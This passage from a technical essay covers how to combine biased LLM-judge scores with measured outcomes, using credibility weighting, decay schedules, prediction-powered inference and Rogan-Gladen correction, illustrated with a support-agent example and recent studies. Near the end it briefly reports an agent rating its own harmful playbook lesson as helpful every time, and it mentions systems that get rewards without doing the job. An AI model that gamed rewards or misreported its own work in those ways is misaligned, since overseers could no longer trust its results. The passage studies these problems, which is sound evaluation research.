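$$\frac{K}{n+K} = \frac{K}{qt+K} = \frac{K/q}{t+K/q},$$

which is a harmonic schedule that starts at 1 and has $h = K/q$. For the lenient judge, with $K$ about 10 and outcomes in 1% of rounds, $h$ is about 1,000 rounds. For a judge with a bias of 0.05 it is 9,100.

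Choosing $h$, $r$ or $N$ for a fixed schedule therefore means estimating the judge's reliability, even if nobody at the company wrote an estimate down. *Scheduled Sampling* says much the same about its own constants, which depend on how fast the researcher expects training to converge. Choosing the schedule also means forecasting how many outcomes will arrive. If the follow-up checks stop for a month, the judge's weight keeps falling with no new outcomes to replace it.

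In training, a floor under the weight, like the one in *ATOD*, is meant to stop the student model from drifting too far. In an estimate, however, a floor of 0.1 leaves a permanent bias of 0.015, which is as large as the chance error from 1,000 outcomes.

### Accumulating pseudo-observations

Many learning systems combine judge scores and measured outcomes. They keep one running tally, or fit one statistical model to all the data, and add each judge score as a pseudo-observation. They give each measured outcome a weight of 1 and each judge score from round $t$ a weight of $w_t$.

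The judge's influence now depends on the total weight of all its past scores,

$$W = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_t.$$

With outcomes in a share $q$ of rounds, the judge's share of the data is

$$\frac{W}{W + qt},$$

and the residual bias is that share multiplied by $b$. Lowering $w_t$ makes new scores count for less, but it does nothing to scores already in the tally.

Under the earlier exponential schedule, with outcomes in 1% of rounds, the judge scores' weights add up to about 100, nearly all of it from the first few hundred rounds. At round 1,000, the tally holds ten outcomes and judge scores with a total weight of about 100, so 91% of the bias remains even though a new score has a weight of only 0.00005. At round 10,000, there are 100 outcomes, and half the bias remains.

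| Schedule for new scores | Judge's share at round 1,000 | At round 10,000 | At round 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Linear from 1, zero at round 200 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Exponential from 1, r = 0.01 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Harmonic from 1, h = 100 | 96% | 82% | 41% |

Even a small constant weight on judge scores can preserve most of the judge's bias. At a weight of 0.1, each score counts for a tenth as much as an outcome, but there are 100 scores for every outcome. The scores therefore carry ten times as much total weight as the outcomes, and 91% of the bias remains permanently.

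Under any schedule that falls to zero, measured outcomes will eventually outweigh the judge, provided they keep arriving at a steady rate. The guarantee therefore still holds, but it sets no time limit. With the harmonic schedule in the table, the judge still supplies 41% of the data after 100,000 conversations. An agent with 10,000 conversations a month reaches that point in ten months, while a customer group with 500 a month takes over 16 years.

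The tally also makes the company too confident. At round 1,000 it resembles 110 observations with a 79% success rate, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The true rate of 65% is more than three standard errors below that. The standard error is too small because only ten of the 110 observations are real and the formula ignores the bias that the judge's scores share.

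### A bandit study of judge weights

Pershin and colleagues tested this accumulating design in 2026 on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. The learner must try options to learn about them, but it loses potential reward each time it tries a bad one. Regret measures this loss as the total reward from always choosing the best option minus the total the learner earned.

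Their learner, LinUCB, predicts each option's reward from the details of the case, adds a bonus for options it has little data on, and chooses the option with the highest total. After each round, the language model GPT-4o-mini predicts the reward that each unchosen option would have earned. The learner adds these predictions to its data as pseudo-observations.

Pershin and colleagues first analyse what the weight does. Suppose an option has $n$ real observations with variance $\sigma^2$, and $m$ predictions with weight $w$ each. The predictions share a bias $b$ and have independent noise with variance $v$. For a simple average, the bias and variance of the estimate are

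$$\text{bias} = \frac{mwb}{n+mw}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n\sigma^2 + mw^2v}{(n+mw)^2}.$$

(Their proposition has $\sigma^2$ in place of $n\sigma^2$. That looks like a slip, because without any predictions the variance would then fall as $1/n^2$, whereas the variance of an average falls as $1/n$.) Putting more weight on the predictions adds bias, but it can reduce the variance when there are few real observations.

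They conclude that the best weight is proportional to $1/(v+b^2)$, so a less accurate model should count for less. This leaves out how many predictions there are. If we add the squared bias to the variance and find the minimum, the best weight for each prediction is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{v + mb^2}.$$

The noise $v$ averages out over many predictions but the shared bias doesn't, so $b^2$ is multiplied by $m$. As $m$ grows, the total weight $mw^*$ approaches $\sigma^2/b^2$, which is the credibility constant $K$ for a judge whose error is all bias. The lenient support judge should have a total weight of about ten, whether it has scored 1,000 conversations or 10,000, but the exponential schedule gave it 100.

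To set the weight in practice, Pershin and colleagues propose "calibration gating". Before the learner sees each reward, the model predicts it, and the system keeps a running average $E_t$ of the squared errors. The weight is

$$w_t = w_0\, e^{-\eta E_t},$$

so it falls when the model's predictions are poor. They also define harmonic, power-law and exponential schedules based on time, and suggest multiplying one of these by the gate so that the weight both responds to accuracy and is certain to vanish. But they ran only constant and gated weights, so the study has no experimental result on time-based decay.

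One task was to recommend one of five news articles, with a reward of 1 for a click. The other was to decide whether to eat a mushroom. Eating an edible mushroom or refusing a poisonous one earned 5 points, eating a poisonous one lost 35, and refusing an edible one earned nothing. Each experiment ran once, for 100 rounds.

| Condition | Regret, news | Regret, mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32 | 265 |
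| General prompt, constant weight 0.1 | 35 | 295 |
| General prompt plus mushroom descriptions, constant weight 0.1 | not run | 365 |
| Prompt asking for click probabilities, constant weight 0.1 | 26 | not run |
| Prompt asking for click probabilities, gated weight starting at 0.3 | 33 | not run |

The predictions helped only when the prompt asked directly how likely the user was to click each article. Pershin and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt matters more than the schedule. However, the differences are small for a single run. The best news result is six clicks better than using no model. In the mushroom task, eating one poisonous mushroom adds 40 points of regret, which is more than the gap between 265 and 295.

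Gating did worse than the constant weight, and slightly worse than no model. The paper's explanation is that the gate was too aggressive and cut the weight below 0.02, which left a useful model with almost no influence. This doesn't fit the paper's own numbers, because the average squared error settled between 0.05 and 0.08, and with $\eta = 10$ the formula then gives weights between 0.13 and 0.18. The gated model therefore had more weight throughout than the constant one, which had 0.1. That may have been too much, or the difference in performance may have been due to chance.

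A more basic problem with gating on squared error is that the error includes luck in the outcome. Suppose a judge predicts the support agent's true success rate, 65%, exactly. Because each outcome is either 0 or 1, the judge's average squared error is still 0.2275. The lenient judge, which predicts 80%, has an average squared error of 0.25. With $\eta = 10$, the perfect judge would keep 10% of its starting weight and the lenient one 8%. The gate would remove most of the weight from both and hardly distinguish between them. A better gate would subtract the outcome variance first, though with few outcomes the remainder is very noisy.

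### When the judge steers what the company learns

In a bandit problem, early errors also affect which outcomes the learner sees. *Bandits with adversarial scaling* (2020) tested Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Only 25 misleading rounds at the start had a lasting effect on its performance over the next 30,000. A biased judge could do similar damage if the company sends customers to whichever version of its agent looks best, because a version the judge underrates then gets few customers and few outcomes.

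*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) proves that, without prior knowledge of the bias, no rule can use a source of information when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. The proof is for bandits that start with a store of earlier data, which corresponds here to the judge. It compares two situations with identical earlier data, in which option A looks better. A really is better in the first situation, but B is better in the second. A learner can benefit from the data in the first situation only by rarely trying B, so in the second it collects too little evidence to notice that the data are misleading.

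Their solution requires the user to supply an upper limit $V$ on the bias. For each option, the learner calculates two optimistic estimates of the reward. One uses real outcomes only. The other includes the earlier data and adds a safety margin for their bias,

$$\frac{T}{n+T}\,V,$$

where $T$ is the number of earlier observations and $n$ the number of real ones. The fraction is the same as the judge's share $W/(W+qt)$ in the running tally. The learner then uses the lower of the two estimates. If the user can't name any limit, $V$ is infinite and the method ignores the earlier data.

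This result concerns guarantees over all possible cases, and a company may do well in practice with less. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) chooses between news headlines. It counts a language model's prediction of a headline's click rate as 1,000 imaginary views, added once at the start. The researchers picked 1,000 by trying several sizes on past headline tests. This gives a rough idea of how far to trust the model without any theory of its errors. In simulations based on real tests from the website Upworthy, *LOLA* got 7.0% more clicks than the same kind of learner without predictions when headlines averaged 50 views each, and 2.2% more when they averaged 1,000.

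*LOLA* also uses the lower of two estimates, as Cheung and Lyu do. Using only the estimate that includes the imaginary views produced 0.74% more clicks at 50 views per headline, but 0.47% fewer at 1,000. These differences are small, probably because the model's influence was limited from the start.

### Fixed schedules that hold up

The closest thing to a direct contest between fixed schedules and measured progress comes from Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*. They trained AI agents on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments, with rewards only for completing a task. A smaller model that had already learned the tasks gave extra guidance on each word the agent produced. Their adaptive rule sets the weight of that guidance to

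$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\text{student's success rate}}{\text{teacher's success rate}},\ 0\right)$$

and drops the teacher permanently once the student catches up.

Agents trained with the adaptive rule succeeded on 69.7% of tasks. With fixed schedules lasting 80 training updates, success rates were 63.5% for linear decay, 62.2% for a cosine curve and 57.2% for full guidance followed by an abrupt stop. A linear schedule over 20 updates reached 68.3%, but Huang and colleagues found that length only by trying several, and the best length varied between tasks.

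The advantage over a well-tuned schedule is therefore small, and some of it may be chance. Linear schedules over 20, 40, 60 and 80 updates scored 68.3%, 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%, a pattern no simple theory of timing would predict. The researchers tested each final model three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The experiment also used a teacher rather than a judge. Still, it suggests that a fixed schedule can do well when someone has already run the same task often enough to tune it.

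Other recent training methods also remove a temporary aid based on measured results. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) keeps a teacher's answer only while it scores higher than the best of the model's own attempts. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a legal model with temporary rewards for features such as correct citation format, and removes each reward when the score on a separate set of cases stops improving. It then restores the model to its best checkpoint from the period when that reward was active. Restoring the checkpoint matters for the accumulating design because setting a reward to zero doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it.

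A company with a running tally can also deal with old scores directly, either by gradually reducing the weight of the judge's scores alone or by entering the judge's prediction once with a total weight of $K$. Both would work better than fading all data, as *ParetoBandit* (2026) does. That system assigns requests to different language models and multiplies the weight of past data by 0.997 at each step, which gives it a memory of about 333 steps. If the support company did this on top of its exponential schedule, the judge's share would fall from 69% at round 1,000 to about 10% at round 2,000. But outcomes would fade too, and with outcomes in only 1% of rounds, the company would never have more than about seven outcomes' worth of information. Its typical error would stay near 0.19.

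The simplest repair is to write the schedule in outcomes instead of days or rounds. Game-playing programs have long done this. When a program searches through possible moves, it can get a quick but biased value for a move from games in which someone played that move later on. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), the weight on this quick value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{3n+c}},$$

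where $n$ counts real trials. The weight falls to one half when $n = c$, so $c$ has the same meaning as the credibility constant, although the weight then falls more slowly. *Generalized Rapid Action Value Estimation in Memory-Constrained Environments* (2026) uses a version with an explicit bias setting $\beta$. When there are many quick values, its weight becomes $1/(1+\beta n)$, which is exactly the credibility formula with $K = 1/\beta$.

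A company could likewise announce in advance that the judge's weight will be $10/(10+n)$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes measured so far. This rule is as simple as a calendar schedule, and three lucky successes can't change it. The judge's weight still approaches zero as outcomes accumulate, but unlike on a calendar schedule, it stops falling if outcomes stop coming. The company has to guess $K$ (10 here), just as it would have to guess a decay rate, and a guess based on earlier agents may be good enough. The rule would still phase out a judge that had improved in the meantime.

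A schedule based on time makes the most sense when the company has a reason to remove the judge by a certain date and can pay for the measured outcomes to replace it. If it wants the judge gone by round 1,000 and will accept a typical error of 0.05, it needs 91 outcomes by then, so it must follow up about 9% of conversations rather than 1%.

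## Keep the judge and use outcomes to correct it

Credibility weighting and decay schedules both eventually remove all or nearly all of the judge's influence on the estimate. A company can instead keep the judge permanently, use measured outcomes to estimate the judge's error, and subtract that error. It can then keep using the judge's scores for the many cases whose outcomes it never learns. Even a very biased judge can be useful if it tends to give higher scores to the conversations that went well.

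### Subtracting the measured error

The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs $n$ labelled cases, which have both a judge score and an outcome, and $N$ unlabelled cases, which have only a score. Let $\bar{X}$ be the average outcome on the labelled cases, $\bar{s}_n$ the average judge score on the same cases, and $\bar{s}_N$ the average judge score on the unlabelled ones. Then

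$$\text{estimate} = \bar{X} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_N - \bar{s}_n).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the company ignores the judge. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula equals $\bar{s}_N - (\bar{s}_n - \bar{X})$, the judge's average on the unlabelled cases minus its measured error on the labelled ones.

If the labelled cases are a random sample, both judge averages have the same expected value, $p + b$. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

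$$p + \lambda\,[(p+b) - (p+b)] = p.$$

The bias cancels for any $\lambda$ that the company fixes in advance, however large $b$ is. The choice of $\lambda$ affects only the variance. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give the variance as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda c}{n} + \lambda^2 V\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the judge's scores from case to case and $c$ is their covariance with the outcomes. The second term is the gain from using the judge, and the third is the noise that its scores add. The total is smallest at

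$$\lambda^* = \frac{c}{V}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N},$$

where the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between judge scores and outcomes. When unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is close to $(1-r^2)$ times the variance from using outcomes alone. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 25%, and 0.9 cuts it by 81%. Ten unlabelled cases for each labelled one give 91% of the possible reduction, so the company doesn't need to pay for millions of judge scores.

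In practice, the company has to estimate $c$ and $V$ from its own data. If it chooses $\lambda$ using the same outcomes it averages, a small bias returns, but it shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows. Three straight successes still produce an estimate of 100%, because the estimated covariance is zero, which makes $\lambda$ zero too.

### Correcting the lenient judge

Suppose the lenient judge gives each support conversation a pass or a fail. Out of every 200, the agent solves 130 and leaves 70 unsolved. The judge passes 125 of the solved ones and 35 of the unsolved ones, so its pass rate is 80%, while the true rate is 65%, as before. The judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes.

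The company handles 10,000 conversations in a month and checks the outcomes of 100 chosen at random. In that sample the agent solved 60 problems and the judge passed 76 conversations. The judge passed 80% of the other 9,900. The best $\lambda$ is 0.65, so the estimate is

$$0.60 + 0.65 \times (0.80 - 0.76) = 0.626.$$

The lower pass rate in the sample suggests that the company happened to check some unusually difficult conversations, so the method raises the estimate. The method doesn't use the judge's 80% as evidence of the actual success rate, so the estimate would be the same if all the judge's scores were another ten points too high.

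The typical error is 0.040, compared with 0.048 for the 100 outcomes alone. The company would need about 143 outcomes to get the same accuracy without the judge.

### A hundred labels and a live test

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used the method to choose a search system for an Indian shopping app. Customers often typed Hindi words in Latin script, which the search engine handled badly, so the team had a language model rewrite the queries in English. They compared two versions of the rewriting with the existing search. Experts spent two hours labelling the results of 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results of another 8,400. The team scored each system by the share of its first four results that were relevant.

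| | Existing search | Rewriting, version 1 | Rewriting, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| 100 labelled queries alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales in the live test | baseline | +4.07% | +1.74% |

(Divekar and Majumder shifted the relevance figures to keep the real ones confidential, so only the differences between systems are meaningful.)

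The raw judge put version 2 slightly ahead. The corrected estimate put version 1 ahead, and version 1 then did better with real customers. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, credits the correction with restoring the ability to tell the systems apart. But the 100 labelled queries alone gave the same order, so the live test doesn't show that the company needed the correction. The corrected order also narrowly reverses if only the first search result counts, with version 1 at 59.5% and version 2 at 59.7%.

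A test on public shopping data measures the gain more directly, because the researchers knew the labels they had hidden. With 30 labelled queries and 60,000 judged ones, the correction lowered the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50, which would take 48 labels without the judge. However, another table in *PRECISE* gives the corrected error as 4.45 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean no gain. A cheaper judge, Claude 3 Haiku, reached 3.86 for $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet.

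### Yes-or-no judges and changing success rates

An older correction comes from medical screening, where an imperfect test also counts some healthy people as ill and misses some who are. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It uses two properties of the judge: its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of real failures that it fails. The judge's expected pass rate is

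$$\text{pass rate} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0),$$

and solving for the true success rate gives

$$p = \frac{\text{pass rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The lenient judge passes 125 of 130 successes, so $q_1 = 0.96$, and rejects half of the 70 failures, so $q_0 = 0.5$. With a pass rate of 0.80, the formula gives 0.65.

The formula also shows that a judge with constant error rates doesn't have a constant bias. The lenient judge would give an agent that solves 50% of problems a pass rate of 73%, and one that solves 90% a pass rate of 92%. Its bias is 23 points in the first case and less than two in the second, because the second agent has few failures for the judge to overlook.

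The choice of correction method matters when a company reuses old labels. Suppose it measured the judge's error when the agent was solving 65% of problems, and a bad update then lowers the agent's solve rate to 50%. The judge's pass rate falls from 80% to 73%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labelled cases and $\lambda = 1$ estimates the solve rate at 58%, because it subtracts the old error of 15 points from the new pass rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate of 50%.

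Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of shift in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They held the true success rate at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but the subtraction used in prediction-powered inference was wrong by up to ten points in either direction. The simulation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the length or style of the answers could change them.

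The price of this robustness is a higher variance. The formula divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.46 for the lenient judge, so any error in the numerator more than doubles. If the labelled cases are a random sample and unlabelled cases are plentiful, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1-r^2}{r^2}.$$

This variance is $1/r^2$ times that of prediction-powered inference, and it is lower than the variance from outcomes alone only if $r^2$ is above one half. The lenient judge's $r^2$ is 0.30, which gives a typical error of 0.072 with 100 labelled cases. The company would do better to ignore the judge and average the 100 outcomes.

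Lee and colleagues work out the same condition in terms of error rates. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right more than 85% of the time for there to be any success rate at which it beats human labels. At 90% accuracy, it beats them if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%, so it does worse than human labels for an agent that solves 90% of problems.

They then tested whether real judges meet the condition, treating human preferences between two chatbot answers as the truth. None of the seven judges met it on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, although the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an apparently easier set of comparisons.

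The added variance can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots 100 times, each time using a random tenth of the human votes to estimate each judge's error rates.

| Judge | Fully correct ranking, raw scores | Fully correct ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for the correction | 61% | 75% |

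For the first two judges, the correction removed a bias that had distorted the ranking almost every time. GPT-4.1's biases hardly affected the ranking, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise. With four times as many labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too. A company can't tell from the raw scores which kind of judge it has.

### Why correction saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much any correction can save. They first proved that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method that works only from the scores and outcomes can have a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best $\lambda$. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most

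$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

Their main result is that $r^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it judges. The correction then helps no more than doubling the number of labels would, even with unlimited judge scores.

For example, suppose an agent fails 100 tasks out of 1,000, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are successes that it wrongly flags as failures. It then catches all 100 failures, but half of its 200 flags are wrong. In this case $r^2$ is 0.44, so the company needs 44% fewer labels. If some of the mistakes are failures that the judge misses, the reduction is smaller.

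The theorem compares the share of cases the judge gets right, which must be at least half, with the model's success rate. This comparison makes most sense where judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Where checking is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and the limit loosens. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle be worth having up to four times as many labels. The limit also assumes that the company picks cases to label uniformly at random. Sampling separately from different types of case can in principle do better, but in their tests it rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

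As agents improve, the theorem's limit will probably apply to more companies. The lenient judge is right about 80% of conversations, well above the agent's 65%, so the limit doesn't apply to it. If the company improves its agent to 95%, the limit will apply to any judge that is right 95% of the time or less.

A judge can also fall far short of the limit, as the lenient one does when it saves only 30% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues found the same in experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B judge other models' answers. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below, except when strong judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the chatbot test MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to two for some models but never reached it. The gain rose when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no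 verdicts, and it slightly exceeded two for a model five points less accurate than the judge. These models are old now, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it assesses.

High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a saving. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of cases at random. The judge agrees with the outcome in 90.5% of cases and has no bias, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the outcomes, so it saves nothing.

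Dorner and colleagues also show why the company has to measure the judge's error again for each agent. Suppose a weaker model judges several better models by comparing their answers to yes-or-no questions with its own. If each better model is right whenever the judge is right, and also in some other cases, the raw scores rank the better models in exactly the wrong order, because every extra correct answer counts as a mistake.

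### When to correct and when to blend

Credibility weighting uses only the judge's average score, so it works best when that average is close to the truth. Prediction-powered inference uses only the differences between the judge's scores across cases, so a constant error doesn't affect it. The random judge in the last example would therefore be excellent for credibility weighting. A judge that scored every conversation exactly 0.4 too high would be nearly worthless for it but perfect for prediction-powered inference.

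The judge's credibility weight falls towards zero as outcomes accumulate, but the best $\lambda$ depends on the share of cases with known outcomes. For the lenient judge, it stays at about 0.62 as long as the company checks 6% of conversations. It reaches zero only if the company learns every outcome, because there are then no missing outcomes for the judge to help estimate.

The table below compares typical errors for the lenient judge, assuming that unlabelled cases are plentiful and the company knows the best weights. The last column is for a blend of the corrected estimate and the judge's raw average.

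| Known outcomes | Outcomes only | Credibility weighting | Correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.132 | 0.230 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.126 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Correction removes the bias on average, but with three outcomes its estimate of that bias is so noisy that the company is better off accepting some bias. With 100 outcomes, correction is ahead. It continues to reduce the error by 17% at any sample size, whereas the benefit of credibility weighting fades. Setting the two error formulas equal gives the number of outcomes at which correction takes the lead:

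$$n = K\,\frac{1-r^2}{r^2}.$$

For the lenient judge this is 23 outcomes, and for a judge with the same correlation but a bias of only 0.05 it is about 210. The support agent as a whole collects more than 210 outcomes within a couple of weeks, but a new version with six outcomes a month needs four months to collect 23 and almost three years to collect 210.

Small groups of customers have the same difficulty. If a company measures the judge's error over all groups combined and subtracts that same figure for every group, the judge spread remains, however many outcomes the company has in total. To remove the spread too, the company needs enough outcomes in every group.

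### Adaptive shrinkage

Li and Ignatiadis combine the two methods. For each group $j$, they first calculate a corrected estimate with its own best $\lambda$. They then blend it with the judge's raw average for that group, giving the corrected estimate the weight

$$\frac{\omega}{\omega + \tilde{\sigma}_j^2}.$$

Here $\tilde{\sigma}_j^2$ is the variance of the group's corrected estimate, and $\omega$ is a constant shared by all groups. Ideally, $\omega$ is roughly the judge's average squared error across groups, $b^2 + \tau^2$. The weight is therefore a credibility weight, but correction reduces the outcome variance to $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$, which multiplies the credibility constant $K$ by $1-r^2$. For the lenient judge, $K$ falls from ten to seven.

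The method chooses $\omega$ by comparing the corrected estimate with the judge's average in every group. The squared gap between them reflects both the judge's error and chance error in the corrected estimate. The method subtracts the chance part, which it can calculate, to get an unbiased estimate of the total squared error for any value of $\omega$. It then picks the value with the lowest estimated error. Li and Ignatiadis prove that, as the number of groups grows, the result is at least as accurate on average as the better of the corrected estimate and the judge's average.

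They tested this by hiding most of the true labels in two large datasets. One task was to estimate the average star rating of each of 200 food products, using the true ratings from a random fifth of its reviews and a language model's predicted ratings for the rest. The other was to estimate the share of spiral galaxies in each of 122 groups, with an image classifier making the predictions. The table gives typical errors, in stars for the reviews and as a share for the galaxies.

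| Method | Reviews, untuned model | Reviews, tuned model | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known labels only | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.046 |
| Predictor only | 0.203 | 0.063 | 0.085 |
| Correction only | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Shrinkage only | 0.126 | 0.062 | 0.039 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

With the tuned model, the raw predictions were more accurate than the corrected ones, because each product had too few labels to measure a small bias well. With the other two predictors, the corrected predictions were much better than the raw ones. Adaptive shrinkage had the lowest error in all three cases, and it did not require anyone to specify which kind of predictor was being used.

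Neither task involved a judge scoring an AI agent. The method also needs many groups to choose $\omega$ well, so a company with four product lines couldn't rely on it. Because it uses one constant for every group, it still pulls a group's estimate towards the judge when the judge is unusually wrong about that group. Even with the tuned model, about one product in five ended up with a worse estimate than its known labels alone would have given.

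### Different weights for different comparisons

The best $\lambda$ can also vary between comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to sites that rank language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Its theory gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. The weight can be close to zero for pairs where the judge predicts people's preferences badly, and larger where it predicts them well.

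Sites that rank models by asking people to compare pairs usually ask more often about the models near the top. Ordinary prediction-powered inference assumes that the pairs are chosen at random, so Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each human answer by the probability that the site would choose that pair. Rarely chosen pairs then count for more, which can make the estimate very noisy. A good judge reduces the noise because the method then scales up only the part of the answer that the judge failed to predict.

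The experiment used ten models, 10,000 human comparisons and 30,000 further prompts that had only judge scores. The "human" preferences came from a reward model, and all pairs shared one weight, so the experiment didn't test the separate weights. Compared with using the human comparisons alone, the correction lowered the average squared error by 36% and raised the share of runs that recovered the exact ranking from 29% to 36%. In another test, the site chose its comparisons to identify the single best model. It did so with statistical confidence in 52% of runs without the judge and 74% with it. When the site concentrated on the leading models, ordinary prediction-powered inference produced 90% confidence intervals that, for at least one pair of models, almost never contained the true difference.

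A support company has the same problem if it sends most customers to whichever version of its agent is ahead. It would need to record the probability of each assignment and keep every version's share from falling to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's preferences are at all unpredictable and the chance of asking about a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual pace, however good the judge is.

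A better judge reduces how often the site has to ask about expensive pairs. In a simulation with four models, a judge that knew the exact probability of each preference cut the cost of running the comparisons by 53% with no loss of accuracy. A judge halfway between that one and a useless one cut the cost by 14%.

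## Follow outcomes at once, or keep judgement in charge

Credibility weighting, decay schedules and correction all take measured outcomes as the standard, but differ over what to do with the judge. The two remaining positions are more radical. Some researchers would follow measured outcomes wherever they exist and use judges only for advice. Others expect an AI system rewarded for results to find ways to get them without doing the job, so they want an overseer who looks ahead to decide what counts as good work.

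Both groups write mainly about training, where scores change what the system does next. A measure can be accurate enough to estimate a success rate and still fail once developers train a system to score highly on it.

### The argument for following outcomes

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts "human prejudgement" with grounded rewards. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, because the report measures the recipe's result. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a tutoring system and resting heart rate for a health assistant.

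Silver and Sutton object to prejudgement mainly because it limits how good a system can become. A system that learns from a rater's approval can't discover a strategy that the rater undervalues, however well the strategy works. They add that a system trained on the expert opinion of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that people got beyond those terms only by making hypotheses and testing them against the world.

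Silver and Sutton are discussing human raters, but an AI judge that reads a support transcript also prejudges. Training on the lenient judge's scores, for example, would favour a confident agent over a modest one that solves more problems.

Their example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with software that checks proofs. With a checker that fast and reliable, the weighting problem hardly arises, because the number of outcomes $n$ runs into the millions and any judge's credibility constant $K$ is negligible by comparison.

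If a company has only six outcomes for a new version of its agent, following them at once would mean treating three lucky successes as evidence that the version is good. Silver and Sutton expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once AI systems act in the world, which may be true in general but doesn't help this company.

### A randomised test of agents' own lessons

Some AI agents write down lessons after each task and read them before later tasks. The agent usually judges which lessons are worth keeping. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a list of lessons a playbook and compares the agent's judgement with a randomised experiment.

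The experiments tested two playbook systems, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, with three open models on simulated tasks that involved operating apps, shopping online and doing household chores. The playbooks had erratic effects. On one set of app tasks, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 78.4 out of 100 with no playbook. It then scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three different playbooks, each of which it had written from the same training tasks in a different order.

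One harmful lesson was that the agent should always give a concrete answer when it closed a task. Many tasks expected no answer, but with such rules in its instructions, the model gave one on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. When the model reviewed its own work, it tagged the lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The lesson applied to every task, so the model had no attempts without it for comparison.

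The experiment supplied that comparison. Pham and colleagues sorted each playbook's lessons into eight blocks by topic. For every practice task they included or left out each block at random, with equal probability. The estimated effect of a block is the average success with it minus the average success without it. Each average uses about half of the $n$ attempts, so the variance of the difference is about

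$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

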